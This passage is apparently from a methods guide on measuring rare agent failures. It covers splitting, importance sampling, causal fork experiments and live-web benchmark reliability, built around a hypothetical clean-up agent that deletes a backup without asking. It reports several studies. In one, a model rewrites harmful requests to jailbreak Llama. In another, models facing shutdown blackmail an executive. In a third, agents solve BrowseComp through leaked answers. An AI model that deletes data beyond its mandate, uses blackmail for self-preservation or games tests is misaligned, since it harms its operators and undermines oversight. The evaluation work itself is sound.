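| Deletes it without asking | About 50 snapshots | 1,000 | 20 |

López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, use this method to estimate how often a wireless network fails to recover from a disruption. They give an approximation for its accuracy, in which p is the rate at a stage and M is the number of continuations there:

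(relative standard error)² ≈ sum over stages of (1 − p) / (p × M)

For the backup, the sum is (9 + 19 + 49) / 1,000 = 0.077, so the standard error is about 28% of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 130,000 complete runs to get the same standard error, while splitting needs 3,000 runs, two thirds of which start partway through the task.

The last stage contributes most of the error, so it should get the most continuations. Splitting the same 3,000 continuations into about 630, 910 and 1,460 reduces the error to 26%. López and Azarbahram instead continue each stage until it has produced a set number of successes. With 50 successes per stage, this would take about 4,000 continuations and give an error of about 24%. However, stopping on a success makes the estimate about 6% too high on average. Checking the count only after each batch of continuations reduces this bias.

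### What the 28% assumes

The calculation requires complete snapshots and fresh random draws for each continuation. If a restore also resets the model's random seed, 20 forks of a snapshot may provide no more information than one.

The formula treats the stages as independent, but anything unusual about the snapshots from earlier stages carries over to later ones. It also treats the continuations within a stage as independent, and it works only if each stage produces a reasonable number of successes. With 100 continuations per stage instead of 1,000, the last stage would produce no deletions about 13% of the time. The estimate would then be zero, and we would learn little about the true rate.

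### Choosing the milestones

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) states that the method's efficiency depends mainly on how the evaluator measures the distance to the failure. With too few milestones, all the runs can end before reaching it. If opening the directory were the only milestone, the agent would go on to delete the backup in 0.1% of continuations, and 1,000 continuations would produce no deletion 37% of the time. With too many milestones, the evaluator wastes time saving and restoring states.

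A milestone helps only if reaching it makes the failure more likely. Listing the largest directories would be a poor milestone if the agent does it in nearly every run. Even with a good milestone, runs that reach it can differ in how close they are to failure. Dengler and colleagues simulate systems in which two states can have the same working parts, but one is much closer to failure because of when each part is due to break. Similarly, two agents may both have opened the backup directory, one with plenty of free disk space and the other with almost none.

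The evaluator's software also has to detect a milestone as soon as the agent reaches it. If the agent's reasoning is hidden, the software can't detect when the agent judges the backup stale. A visible action, such as checking the files' dates, could be used as the milestone instead.

Some failures bypass the milestones. An agent might run `rm -rf /data/*` and delete the backup without ever opening its directory. If this happened in 1 run out of 2,000, the total deletion rate would be 6 in 10,000, six times the rate along the expected route. The evaluator should therefore check for a missing backup in every run and count any such deletion as having passed all the remaining milestones. Splitting makes a failure easier to measure only along routes the evaluator has thought of, so even with this check, there is a 61% chance that the 1,000 runs in the first stage would contain no such deletion.

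### Forks from too few starting states

In the last stage of the example, 1,000 continuations start from only 50 snapshots, about 20 from each. If the correlation between forks of the same snapshot is 0.3, the correction for clustered data that Kaur uses gives

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 149

The 1,000 forks therefore give about as much information as 149 independent runs. Adding more forks from these 50 snapshots would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to at most 50 / 0.3, or about 167, independent runs.

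A correlation of 0.3 could mean that three of the 50 snapshots lead to a deletion about 31% of the time and the other 47 never do. Perhaps in those three, the agent had written that nobody had used the directory for a year. Another set of 50 snapshots would have about a 4% chance of including none like these, and the evaluator would then get an estimate of zero however many times each snapshot was forked.

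If the second stage has the same correlation, its 1,000 continuations from 100 snapshots give about as much information as 270 independent ones. The relative standard error of the final estimate rises from 28% to about 64%. Plain sampling would need about 25,000 runs to match that, about eight times as many as splitting. Without the correlation, plain sampling would need more than 40 times as many runs as splitting to match splitting's 28% error.

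The remedy is to collect more distinct snapshots. With 500 snapshots and two forks from each, the last stage would provide about as much information as 769 independent runs. But collecting 500 snapshots would take about 10,000 continuations in the previous stage.

Tracing each deletion back to its original run is also useful. If all 20 deletions descend from two of the original 1,000 runs, the estimate depends heavily on those two. The most reliable way to measure the estimate's error is to repeat the whole procedure several times from the start and see how much the results vary. Unlike the formula, this accounts for every kind of dependence between forks and between stages.

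### Starting from states that no run produced

When a task is too hard for the agent to get far, evaluators sometimes build the later starting states by hand. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues did this for a task called "Implement paper", which they divided into four milestones. They ran Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra ten times each from a prepared state at every milestone. Each model failed all 40 of its runs.

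*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a record implies about an agent that can keep trying. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 failures are enough to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the 40 failures support the same conclusion for only 10 attempts. Its chance of finishing grows much faster with the number of attempts because it has to pass each milestone only once.

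Both figures assume that the agent would do no better from the states it reaches on its own than from the prepared ones. The 40 runs can't test this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues that found milestone-based estimates can be lower than the real success rate.

This can happen when a hidden cause affects several milestones. Suppose that in 5% of runs, the clean-up agent decides at the start to free as much space as possible, and that it passes two milestones in those runs and neither in the rest. If an evaluator tests each milestone from a fresh prepared state, the agent passes each one 5% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%. The real rate of passing both is 5%, because an agent that passes the first milestone in a run always passes the second.

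Splitting avoids this mistake when it uses snapshots from real runs. The decision is part of the agent's context, so every continuation from the first milestone starts with it. The mistake recurs if the cause lies outside the snapshot, for example if the model provider sends some sessions to a different version of the model.

### Making the failure more likely

Importance sampling changes the agent instead of the starting point. The evaluator tests an altered agent that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the change:

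estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of weights over the failed runs

weight of a run = its probability under the original agent ÷ its probability under the altered agent

The environment responds to a command the same way whichever agent sends it, so its probabilities cancel. The evaluator needs only the probabilities that the two models gave to the tokens in the run.

Suppose the altered agent deletes the backup in 20% of runs, and every way of deleting it is 2,000 times as likely as it is for the original agent. About 200 of 1,000 runs would end in deletion, each with a weight of 1/2,000, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error would be only about 6% of that rate.

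The change rarely makes every kind of failure more likely by the same factor. Suppose half of the original agent's deletions use `rm` and half use a Python script. The altered agent deletes with `rm` far more often than the original does, but with a script only a fifth as often. A test of 1,000 runs will usually contain no script deletions, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In about 1% of tests, a script deletion will appear with a weight of 5, and the estimate will be about 50 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but a single test can be badly wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

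The problem is worse for long runs, because a run's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at each of 2,000 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of more than 400 million.

Importance sampling only requires resetting the environment to its start, but the evaluator must be able to alter the model and read its token probabilities. The same importance weights also let an evaluator reuse another agent's logs. Splitting doesn't change the agent or require token probabilities, so it works with a hosted model if the evaluator can save and restore the environment.

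### Tests on language models

Researchers tested several of these methods on language models in 2026. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu) and *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues) used forms of splitting. Yang and colleagues used importance sampling. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz) made failures more common, then extrapolated back to the original model's failure rate.

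| Study | Models | Event | True rates | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parulekar and Liu | Transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers | A chosen token is the model's most probable next token | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | Less bias than the best earlier method, but more uneven errors |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | A reply that breaks safety rules | Roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | Mean error of 2.6% against an imprecise reference |
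| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | Mostly a chosen word in a text of up to 50 tokens | Down to 10⁻⁹ | For the rarest words in GPT-2, typically within a factor of 15 |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Insecure code in a short completion | A few in 100,000 to 3% | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |

Parulekar and Liu studied random inputs and a single next token, so they had no partly finished run to save. They applied splitting to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They measured distance as the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. At each stage, they kept the activations with the smallest gaps, copied them and moved the copies in small random steps.

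Parulekar and Liu compared the estimates with true rates that earlier researchers had found by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Two importance-sampling methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The best earlier method, which recombines parts of real activations, usually overestimated the rates. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. The earlier method scored better under a rule that heavily penalized underestimates, so an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid false reassurance might prefer it.

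Wang and colleagues tried to avoid choosing milestones by hand. Their method, SCARCE, learns from labeled examples what failures look like in a model's internal representations, then uses closeness to those representations to measure distance from failure. They first tested it on an image classifier that misread slightly altered handwritten digits 0.40% of the time. Ordinary splitting with a badly set threshold gave an estimate of 0.96%, while SCARCE gave estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%. The difference shows how much a bad threshold can matter, but a 0.4% failure rate isn't rare, and plain sampling could measure it to within about 10% with 25,000 samples.

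In SCARCE's language-model test, Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly rewrote harmful requests to get Llama to answer them. The attacks succeeded 5 to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues made the event rare by assuming that only a small fraction of users attack, for instance one in a thousand, and multiplying the success rate by that fraction. The test therefore didn't require the method to find anything the model rarely does. The 2.6% error is also less precise than it looks, because the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to another kind of attack without recalibrating it, the error was about 42%.

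Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. Their method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. For words that GPT-2 produces between once in 10 million and once in 100 million texts of 50 tokens, about 1,100 samples were enough to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling would need about 92 million. Including the compute for training the copy, the method used about 950 times less compute than plain sampling.

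They could check such small rates because, at each step of an ordinary text, they added the probability that the model would write the word next. Every text therefore contributed to the reference rate, even if the word never appeared. They also compared their method with the one in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly modifies whole texts and keeps the changes that bring them closer to the event. That method used somewhat more computing time but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

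The savings were much smaller when the event required three words, at most 35-fold if the words had to appear in a given order and 11-fold if any order would do. For a three-word sequence that occurred in 0.26% of texts, training the copy made the method use about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling. Training also needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event. When the event is a single word, the word's probability works well. For an agent that deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest using something the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command. This can still work if some of the commands are harmless, but the training may miss deletions that use another command.

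Reichherzer and colleagues started from models given extra training to write secure code. They reversed and exaggerated the effect of that training until failures were common, then measured the failure rate and estimated how quickly it fell as they moved back toward the trained model. They used these results to extrapolate the trained model's failure rate, and calculated an importance-sampling estimate from the same samples. Under-coverage affected two of the models, whose altered versions produced none of the insecure programs that had appeared in direct tests. Importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate for one and 11 times the true rate for the other, while extrapolation came within about a third of the true rate for both. Elsewhere, extrapolation also had large errors, including one estimate at 12% of the true rate and another five times too high. When the altered model produced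 nearly all the relevant programs, importance sampling was usually more accurate.

All these experiments measured tokens, short texts or single replies, and none had an agent use tools in an environment. López and Azarbahram's results are for wireless networks, and Dengler and colleagues simulated equipment failures and queues. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyzed records of real agents, but they calculated a bound and did not compare it with a measured failure rate.

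An evaluator who wants to use splitting should therefore test the method first on a more common failure. If the agent deletes some less important directory in about 1% of runs, 5,000 complete runs will measure that rate with a relative standard error of about 14%. The evaluator can then estimate the same rate by splitting, using the same snapshot method and similar milestones to those planned for the rare failure. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should fix the milestones or the snapshots before using splitting on a failure too rare to count directly.

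## Finding which step or detail caused a behaviour

A failure rate doesn't tell the company what to fix. Suppose the agent deletes the backup in 7% of continuations from the moment before its ninth action, and the command output it has just read includes the line "disk critically full". The line may have pushed the agent towards deleting a large directory, or the agent may have been just as likely to do so without it. To find out, the evaluator can run an experiment:

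1. Restore the state before the step in question.
2. Change one thing, such as a line of output, an action or an instruction.
3. Run many continuations with the change and many without it.
4. Compare the failure rates in the two groups, or arms.

### What a log leaves open

A log shows the order of events, and many harmless steps come before a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the agent and step responsible. Their best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the right step only 14.2%.

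The labels are doubtful too. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of these cases and found the label uncertain in 14. In some of those, the system had tried several plans in one run, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly.

Collecting more logs doesn't show which step caused a behaviour. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a model screen job applicants. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer. Similarly, logs from many servers might show more deletions after a "disk critically full" warning even if agents ignored the warning, because full disks tend to contain more large, old directories for agents to delete.

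### Two hundred forks in each arm

In the backup example, the evaluator restores the server and the agent's context to the moment before the ninth action. One arm keeps the context as it was. In the other, the evaluator removes "disk critically full" from the last observation and changes nothing else.

| Arm | Forks | Deletions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the line | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| Without the line | 200 | 4 | 2% |

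difference = 7% − 2% = 5 percentage points

standard error = √(0.07 × 0.93 / 200 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 200) ≈ 2.06 points

95% interval = 5 ± 1.96 × 2.06, or about 1 to 9 points

The line probably makes deletion more likely, but the effect could be small or large. Halving the width of the interval would take 800 forks per arm. An evaluator who tests twenty lines this way should expect about one to show an effect by chance, so a promising result needs a second test with new forks. The result also applies only to this moment in this run, so a general claim about the agent requires snapshots from many runs.

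The evaluator needs to run an unedited arm as well as the edited one, because the original run, in which the agent deleted the backup, is not a fair comparison. The evaluator chose that run because it failed, and most new continuations from the same moment would end well without any edit. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often failed runs succeed when continued without an edit, using agents doing office work for a simulated retailer. When they restored failed runs at a random step, repeated the agent's own action and let it continue, it succeeded 27.7% of the time.

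In their benchmark, a model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The score is the success rate over five continuations with the replacement, minus the rate over five with the original action. In one run, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email. Most models rewrote the email, which usually raised the number of successes from one in five to five in five. Another model instead changed the refund made one step earlier. None of the five continuations with that change succeeded, compared with three of the five with the original refund.

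Five continuations per arm are useful for estimating an average over the benchmark's 62 failures, but too few to judge a single failure. If the change has no effect and three of the ten continuations succeed, all three will be in the same arm about one time in six.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser test. It counts a step as causal if any of three replacements turns failure into success, with no comparison runs in which the step is left unedited. If an agent succeeds on 27.7% of second attempts anyway, an irrelevant step would pass this test 62% of the time. In three of their four benchmarks, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues also predicted the outcome instead of running the agent from the replaced step.

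The check for failure must also be reliable, because a test that sometimes fails for no reason can distort the difference between the arms. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which forks the environments of coding agents during training, reran the tests three times and discarded 6.8% of candidate tasks for inconsistent results.

Finally, removing the warning from the output doesn't free any disk space, so if the agent checks the disk again in that fork, it may see the same warning one step later. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the direct effect of what the agent reads from the total effect of an event, which includes any change to the environment. The example measures the direct effect of reading the warning at this step.

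### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* is a program that searches a whole run for the step that decided the outcome. It represents the run as

s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y

At step k, the model reads the context sₖ, which contains its instructions, the tool descriptions and all messages so far. It draws an action aₖ from its probabilities given that context, and a tool returns the observation oₖ. At the end, a function supplied by the user gives the run an outcome score y between 0 and 1. This is a causal model because it specifies what each part depends on, so the program can change one part and let everything after it follow. It offers five kinds of change:

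- draw the action again from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace an observation
- edit the earlier context
- switch to a different model from that step on

The program reconstructs state sₖ by replaying the run from its recorded inputs, including the model's outputs. For models that don't repeat exactly, it also reports the action-match rate. After the change, it runs the agent forward many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

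The reconstructed state includes only the agent's context, not the disk. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and real tools with side effects are outside the program's scope. For the clean-up test, the evaluator would also have to snapshot the server.

Drawing an action again shows how much the outcome still depended on that step. For a run that ended in deletion at the ninth action, the results might be:

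| Draw again from | Continuations that delete the backup |
|---|---|
| First action | 4% |
| Ninth action | 7% |
| Tenth action | 100% |

The first action may have been harmless, but it appears to matter most because resampling it also resamples the ninth action. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment, which here is the ninth action.

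Which step the evaluator blames can depend on the number of continuations. Suppose an agent has settled on a deletion but still backs out 2% of the time at the next step. Fifty continuations would rarely distinguish that from never backing out, but 2,000 would, and the evaluator would then blame the next step instead. Reporting the rate for every step is safer. Finding where the agent committed also doesn't explain what prompted the choice, so the evaluator still has to test details such as the disk warning.

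Sometimes two steps cause a failure together. If the server had two copies of the backup, the company would lose its data only if the agent deleted both. Shah tested this case on an artificial process with a known answer. The process failed only if two steps both went wrong, and the published total implies that each went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both would reduce the failure rate from 100% to 9%, so together they account for 91 percentage points. But testing them one at a time gives 91 points for the first, because redrawing it also redraws the second, and 70 for the second, for a total of 161.

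The program divides the credit between steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It keeps the original actions one by one, in different orders, and averages how much each adds to the failure rate. Keeping the first step's action raises the rate from 9% to 30% if the second step's action is still random, and from 30% to 100% if the second step's original action is already kept. The first step's credit is the average of 21 and 70, or 45.5 points, and the second step gets the same. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points for these two steps, nearly zero for an irrelevant third step, and a total of 90.9.

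In a second artificial test, the program correctly identified the middle of three steps as the decisive one. Both tests check the calculation, but not how well the method works on a real agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that Shah gives no figure for the action-match rate.

### Testing explanations in multi-agent runs

Ma and colleagues tested explanations of failures in systems where one agent plans the work and instructs the others. A language model reads the log, proposes what went wrong and rewrites the planner's message. The system then restores a checkpoint from before that message and runs three times from there with the rewritten version.

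Ma and colleagues tested 234 explanations on web-research tasks. They counted an explanation as confirmed if at least two of the three continuations succeeded, which happened in 49 cases. They rejected the explanation in 46 cases, where the agents followed the new message but made little or no progress. In another 16, the agents made progress, but fewer than two continuations succeeded.

The other 123 cases were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the new instruction. In one case, the planner told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down once. An evaluator who edits an instruction therefore has to check that the agent's action changed. Some of the 49 confirmations may have been luck, since the edited runs were compared with the original failure and not with new, unedited continuations.

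### Shared random numbers

Chance accounts for part of any difference between two arms. One fork may draw an unlikely token or suffer a failed download while another doesn't. To reduce this effect, the evaluator can pair each fork in one arm with a fork in the other and give both the same random numbers. The average difference stays the same, but its variance changes:

variance of the difference = variance with the line + variance without it − 2 × covariance

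If the paired forks tend to succeed or fail together, the covariance is positive and the estimate becomes more precise. At best, in the backup example, all four forks that delete without the line have partners that also delete. The interval then narrows from ±4 to ±3 points, which would take about 1.8 times as many forks without pairing.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared models this way on standard question sets and needed up to 75% fewer samples. They proved the benefit only for single-token answers, whereas an agent's run contains thousands of tokens.

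Two forks with the same seed can still get different random numbers for the same event, because a random number generator normally supplies its numbers in order. If one fork uses an extra number, every later event in that fork gets a different one. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the example of a vaccine that has no effect in a simulated epidemic. Checking whether it protects each recipient uses up random numbers, which changes later infections. They solve this by calculating each number from the seed and the event's identity, such as "third download from the package server", regardless of what happened before.

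*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) applied shared random numbers to tool failures in agent training. Each event's identity includes the tool, the resource and the number of earlier attempts, but not the agent's free text, so rewording a request doesn't change whether it fails. The model's own choices stay independent, so pairing removes only the variance from tool failures. Shah leaves shared random numbers for future work because they are hard to align once two forks have different contexts.

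Each pair should have its own random numbers, so that the result doesn't depend on one set of tool failures.

A shared seed can also hide a faulty restore if the restored copies are compared only with each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states five times each, with the same seed each time. Each state's copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had not recorded how far the random number generator had advanced, and saving its position removed every difference.

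### What would have happened in one particular run

The company may want to know whether this backup would have survived without the warning. If the measured rates are exact, the agent deletes the backup in 70 of every 1,000 continuations with the warning and in 20 of every 1,000 without it. At most 20 of the 70 deletions would have happened anyway, so the warning caused at least 50 of them, or 71%, and possibly all 70. Running more forks would make the two rates more precise, but would not show where between 71% and 100% the true share lies.

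To narrow the range, the evaluator has to assume how the randomness in one run carries over to the other. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decides the outcome. With the line, the agent deletes the backup if the number is below 0.07. Without the line, it might delete the backup if the number is below 0.02, so two sevenths of the original deletions would still happen. Or it might delete the backup if the number is above 0.98, so none of them would. Both rules give the same deletion rates, 7% with the line and 2% without it.

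*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) chooses between such rules by assuming that a model would pick the same token again if the change made that token relatively more likely. The Gumbel sampler satisfies this assumption. If nobody recorded the random numbers, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers possible values from the text.

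Even then, a token may not mean the same thing after the change. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the changed version, the agent meets a lion and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the sampling randomness that produced "2" makes the agent that hid from the bear more likely to face the lion. They instead carry over a category of action, such as "cautious", but the answer then depends on the choice of categories. The 5-point difference between the arms doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

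### Hand-written edits and natural alternatives

The main objection to these experiments is that a hand-written edit can put the model in a situation it would never reach. Suppose an agent has just described `/data/old` as junk, and the evaluator inserts "Wait, this may be the only backup" into its reasoning. The agent may ignore the sentence because it doesn't fit what came before. The evaluator might then wrongly conclude that doubt has no effect on deletion.

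An evaluator can resample the step until the model itself writes a suitable alternative. The evaluator restores the reasoning to just before the sentence, lets the model continue many times, and keeps the continuations that express doubt.

Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches in fictional scenarios where models threatened to expose private information. They inserted sentences expressing attitudes such as doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or another run, usually had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. 24.5% of the hand-written sentences had no visible effect on the text right after them, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones.

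Resampling can also remove an idea. A model often repeats a deleted thought later, so Macar and colleagues resampled each time the thought came back, until it stopped recurring. They tested four models in a scenario where an AI system learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the model's decision. Sentences planning blackmail had more influence. Someone reading only the log could easily have blamed the decision on self-preservation. Macar and colleagues caution that their method examines only the text, so it can't rule out an unexpressed motive.

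Natural alternatives can take many attempts to find. If the agent expresses doubt once in 1,000 attempts, the evaluator needs about 1,000 attempts to get one example. The alternatives may also differ from the original in more than the intended idea. A sentence expressing doubt might also suggest asking the administrator, and that suggestion, rather than the doubt, could save the backup. A hand-written edit gives exact control over the wording, but if it has no effect, the evaluator should try resampled versions before dismissing the idea.

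Resampling the model can't remove "disk critically full", because the server printed that line. The evaluator has to change the server so that it doesn't print the warning. If the warning appears when the disk is 95% full, the evaluator can restore the state from before the eighth action, enlarge the disk until it is 94% full, and run the same command again. The new output is genuine, and the agent won't see a contradictory warning if it checks the disk again.

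## Testing agents on live websites and on recordings of them

An evaluator can enlarge the disk on a copied server to stop a warning from appearing, but can't change someone else's website this way. Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest refundable hotel room in Lisbon on a public booking site. In one run, the page shows the banner "Only 1 room left" and the agent books a non-refundable room. To test whether the banner mattered, the evaluator would have to return to that page, remove the banner and have the agent choose again from that point 200 times. But the evaluator's snapshot can't include the booking company's server, and another customer may have booked the room by the second attempt.

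### What an evaluator loses on a live site

Websites change between runs. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of sampled tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, expired within a year. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent's results on 100 live tasks. The reference answers for 13 tasks were out of date or used a different definition from the site's, and 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network.

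A page can change between the run and the grading. In *CAP* (2026), a set of 420 live tasks, the language model that judges an answer may check it against a page that has changed since the agent read it. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, which would let a later evaluator tell an outdated answer from one that was always wrong.

Many sites also block automated visitors. *WebHarbor* (2026) ran Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live sites, and bot detection stopped about 38% of the tasks. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that these checks became more frequent as one address sent more requests, so it ran only one test at a time on each site and waited two minutes before the next.

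At that pace, if each run lasts five minutes and a two-minute wait follows, the 3,000 runs without a failure needed to bound a failure rate below 0.1% take about 15 days on one site. The site's prices, layout and availability will change during that time, so the bound applies to a mixture of conditions that nobody can reproduce.

A single live run can still prove that a behavior can happen, as long as the evaluator saves the screenshots and network traffic, since nobody can go back to the page to check. Repeated live runs can also support a comparison between agents. If two agents are tested in different weeks, their results might differ only because the site made non-refundable rates the default during a sale. Running both agents in random order over the same hours largely removes this problem.

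Random assignment allows some causal tests on a live site. The evaluator could delete the banner in the agent's own browser in a random half of the runs and compare the booking rates. This would give the banner's average effect over the test period. It wouldn't show what the banner did in the run that went wrong, because that would require continuing the run many times from the same page with the same rooms and prices. The evaluator also can't try every action open to the agent, because they can't fork the site at each decision.

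Live runs may also affect each other, as the runs that shared OpenAI's package server did. If one agent posts a question on a public forum, a later agent with the same task may find the replies.

### Eleven results for one set of tasks

In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) examined how much the conditions of live tests vary. They audited WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Booking.com, and compared 11 published evaluations that used it. The reported success rates ranged from 44% to 90.5%.

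Eight of the 11 evaluations didn't state which country the agent ran in, and eight didn't state how they counted runs that a site blocked. The country can change the task. ESPN's home page, for instance, shows or hides some sports depending on the visitor's location, and sites in the European Union often open with a cookie notice that the agent has to dismiss.

More than 75 of the tasks contained fixed dates that have since passed. Evaluators replaced them with future dates, often without explaining how they chose the new dates. The choice of date affects a task's difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach a distant one.

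The evaluators also left out different tasks. Two companies, Convergence and Skyvern, removed 3 and 8 tasks respectively. Browser Use, which makes an agent of the same name, removed 55 that it called impossible, although Akkil and colleagues considered many of them merely difficult. *Back to Basics* removed 48, and *WebHarbor* found that 22% of the tasks, or about 140, were outdated. The teams counted at different times and by different rules, but the choice of which tasks to remove can change an agent's score by more than the difference between leading agents. Browser Use reported 89% success on the 588 tasks it kept. On all 643, the rate would be 81% if the agent failed every removed task and 90% if it passed them all.

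Grading and task changes added further bias. Browser Use had an automatic grader label each run, and people then reviewed only the runs labeled as failures or unclear, so their corrections could only raise the score. Skyvern made at least one task easier by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five.

Akkil and colleagues rewrote the test as 535 tasks with dates set relative to the day of the run, such as 20 days ahead. Each task names the website the agent must use. A person may solve a CAPTCHA (a check meant to block automated visitors) if the site is essential to the task, and the evaluator may repeat a run only if something outside the agent caused the failure. Two people grade each result by written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time.

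Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator agent succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported on the original set. Its success rate was 100% on Apple's site and 35% on Booking.com. With 35 tasks per site, the Booking.com figure has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

The tasks also changed, so the 18-point gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong. Akkil and colleagues removed easy questions, which made up about 15% of the original set. If Operator had passed all of those, its rate on the rest would have been about 85%. About 10% of the new tasks need deeper reasoning or more complex navigation, and if Operator had failed all of these, its rate would still have been about 76%. The remaining difference could come from the stricter rules, changes to the websites or changes to Operator, but no one can rerun the original test on the websites as they were then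 to find out.

Some of these problems are avoidable even on the live web. *Back to Basics* removed tasks based only on their text or website, never on whether any of the compared agents had solved them. The researchers removed a site if at least half of the runs on it ended with the agent reporting a block. They also state that their scores aren't comparable with scores on the full sets.

### Real bookings and leaked answers

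An agent that completes a booking on a live website spends real money. *CAP* leaves out tasks that involve payments, private accounts or emails to real people. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes purchases and bookings but blocks the last step. For each of 153 tasks on 144 live sites, a person first does the task and identifies the network request that would complete it, such as the one that places the order. When the agent's browser sends a matching request, a monitoring program saves its contents and stops it from reaching the site. A language model then judges the agent's run by comparing it with the person's.

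In a check of all 153 tasks, the program stopped every final request in the human runs and never blocked ordinary browsing. But an agent might place the order another way, for instance with a one-click button that sends a different request. Zhang and colleagues guarantee protection only for the requests they identified, and exclude tasks in which an earlier step is irreversible. Blocking the request also hides what would have happened next. The site might have rejected the booking, or the agent might have noticed its mistake on the confirmation page and cancelled.

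The live web may also contain the answers to the test. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected the model's scores on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require extensive browsing. An improved detection method flagged 11 problems that a group of agents working together had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 problems again. The agents still solved eight, so their score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

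For a single agent, Anthropic marked three newly flagged solutions wrong without rerunning them, and that score also fell by 0.24 points. Treating the group's 11 solutions the same way would have lowered its score by about 0.9 points. The corrections were small, but an evaluator can block only the leaks that someone has found, and people may publish new ones at any time. With a fixed recording of the web, the evaluator can search every page for the answers before the test begins.

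### Recording the network traffic

Everything a browser displays from a website arrives in response to network requests. An evaluator can therefore record the responses and serve them again later:

1. The evaluator places a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent's browser and the internet. The browser has to accept the proxy's security certificate so that the proxy can read encrypted pages.
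2. While a person or an agent uses the site, the proxy forwards each request and stores it with the response.
3. The proxy computes a key from each request and files the response under that key. Two requests with the same key count as the same request.
4. For the test, the evaluator cuts off access to the outside web. The proxy looks up the key of each new request and returns the stored response.
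5. If the recording has no response under that key, the proxy follows a rule that the evaluator chose beforehand, such as returning an error and ending the run.

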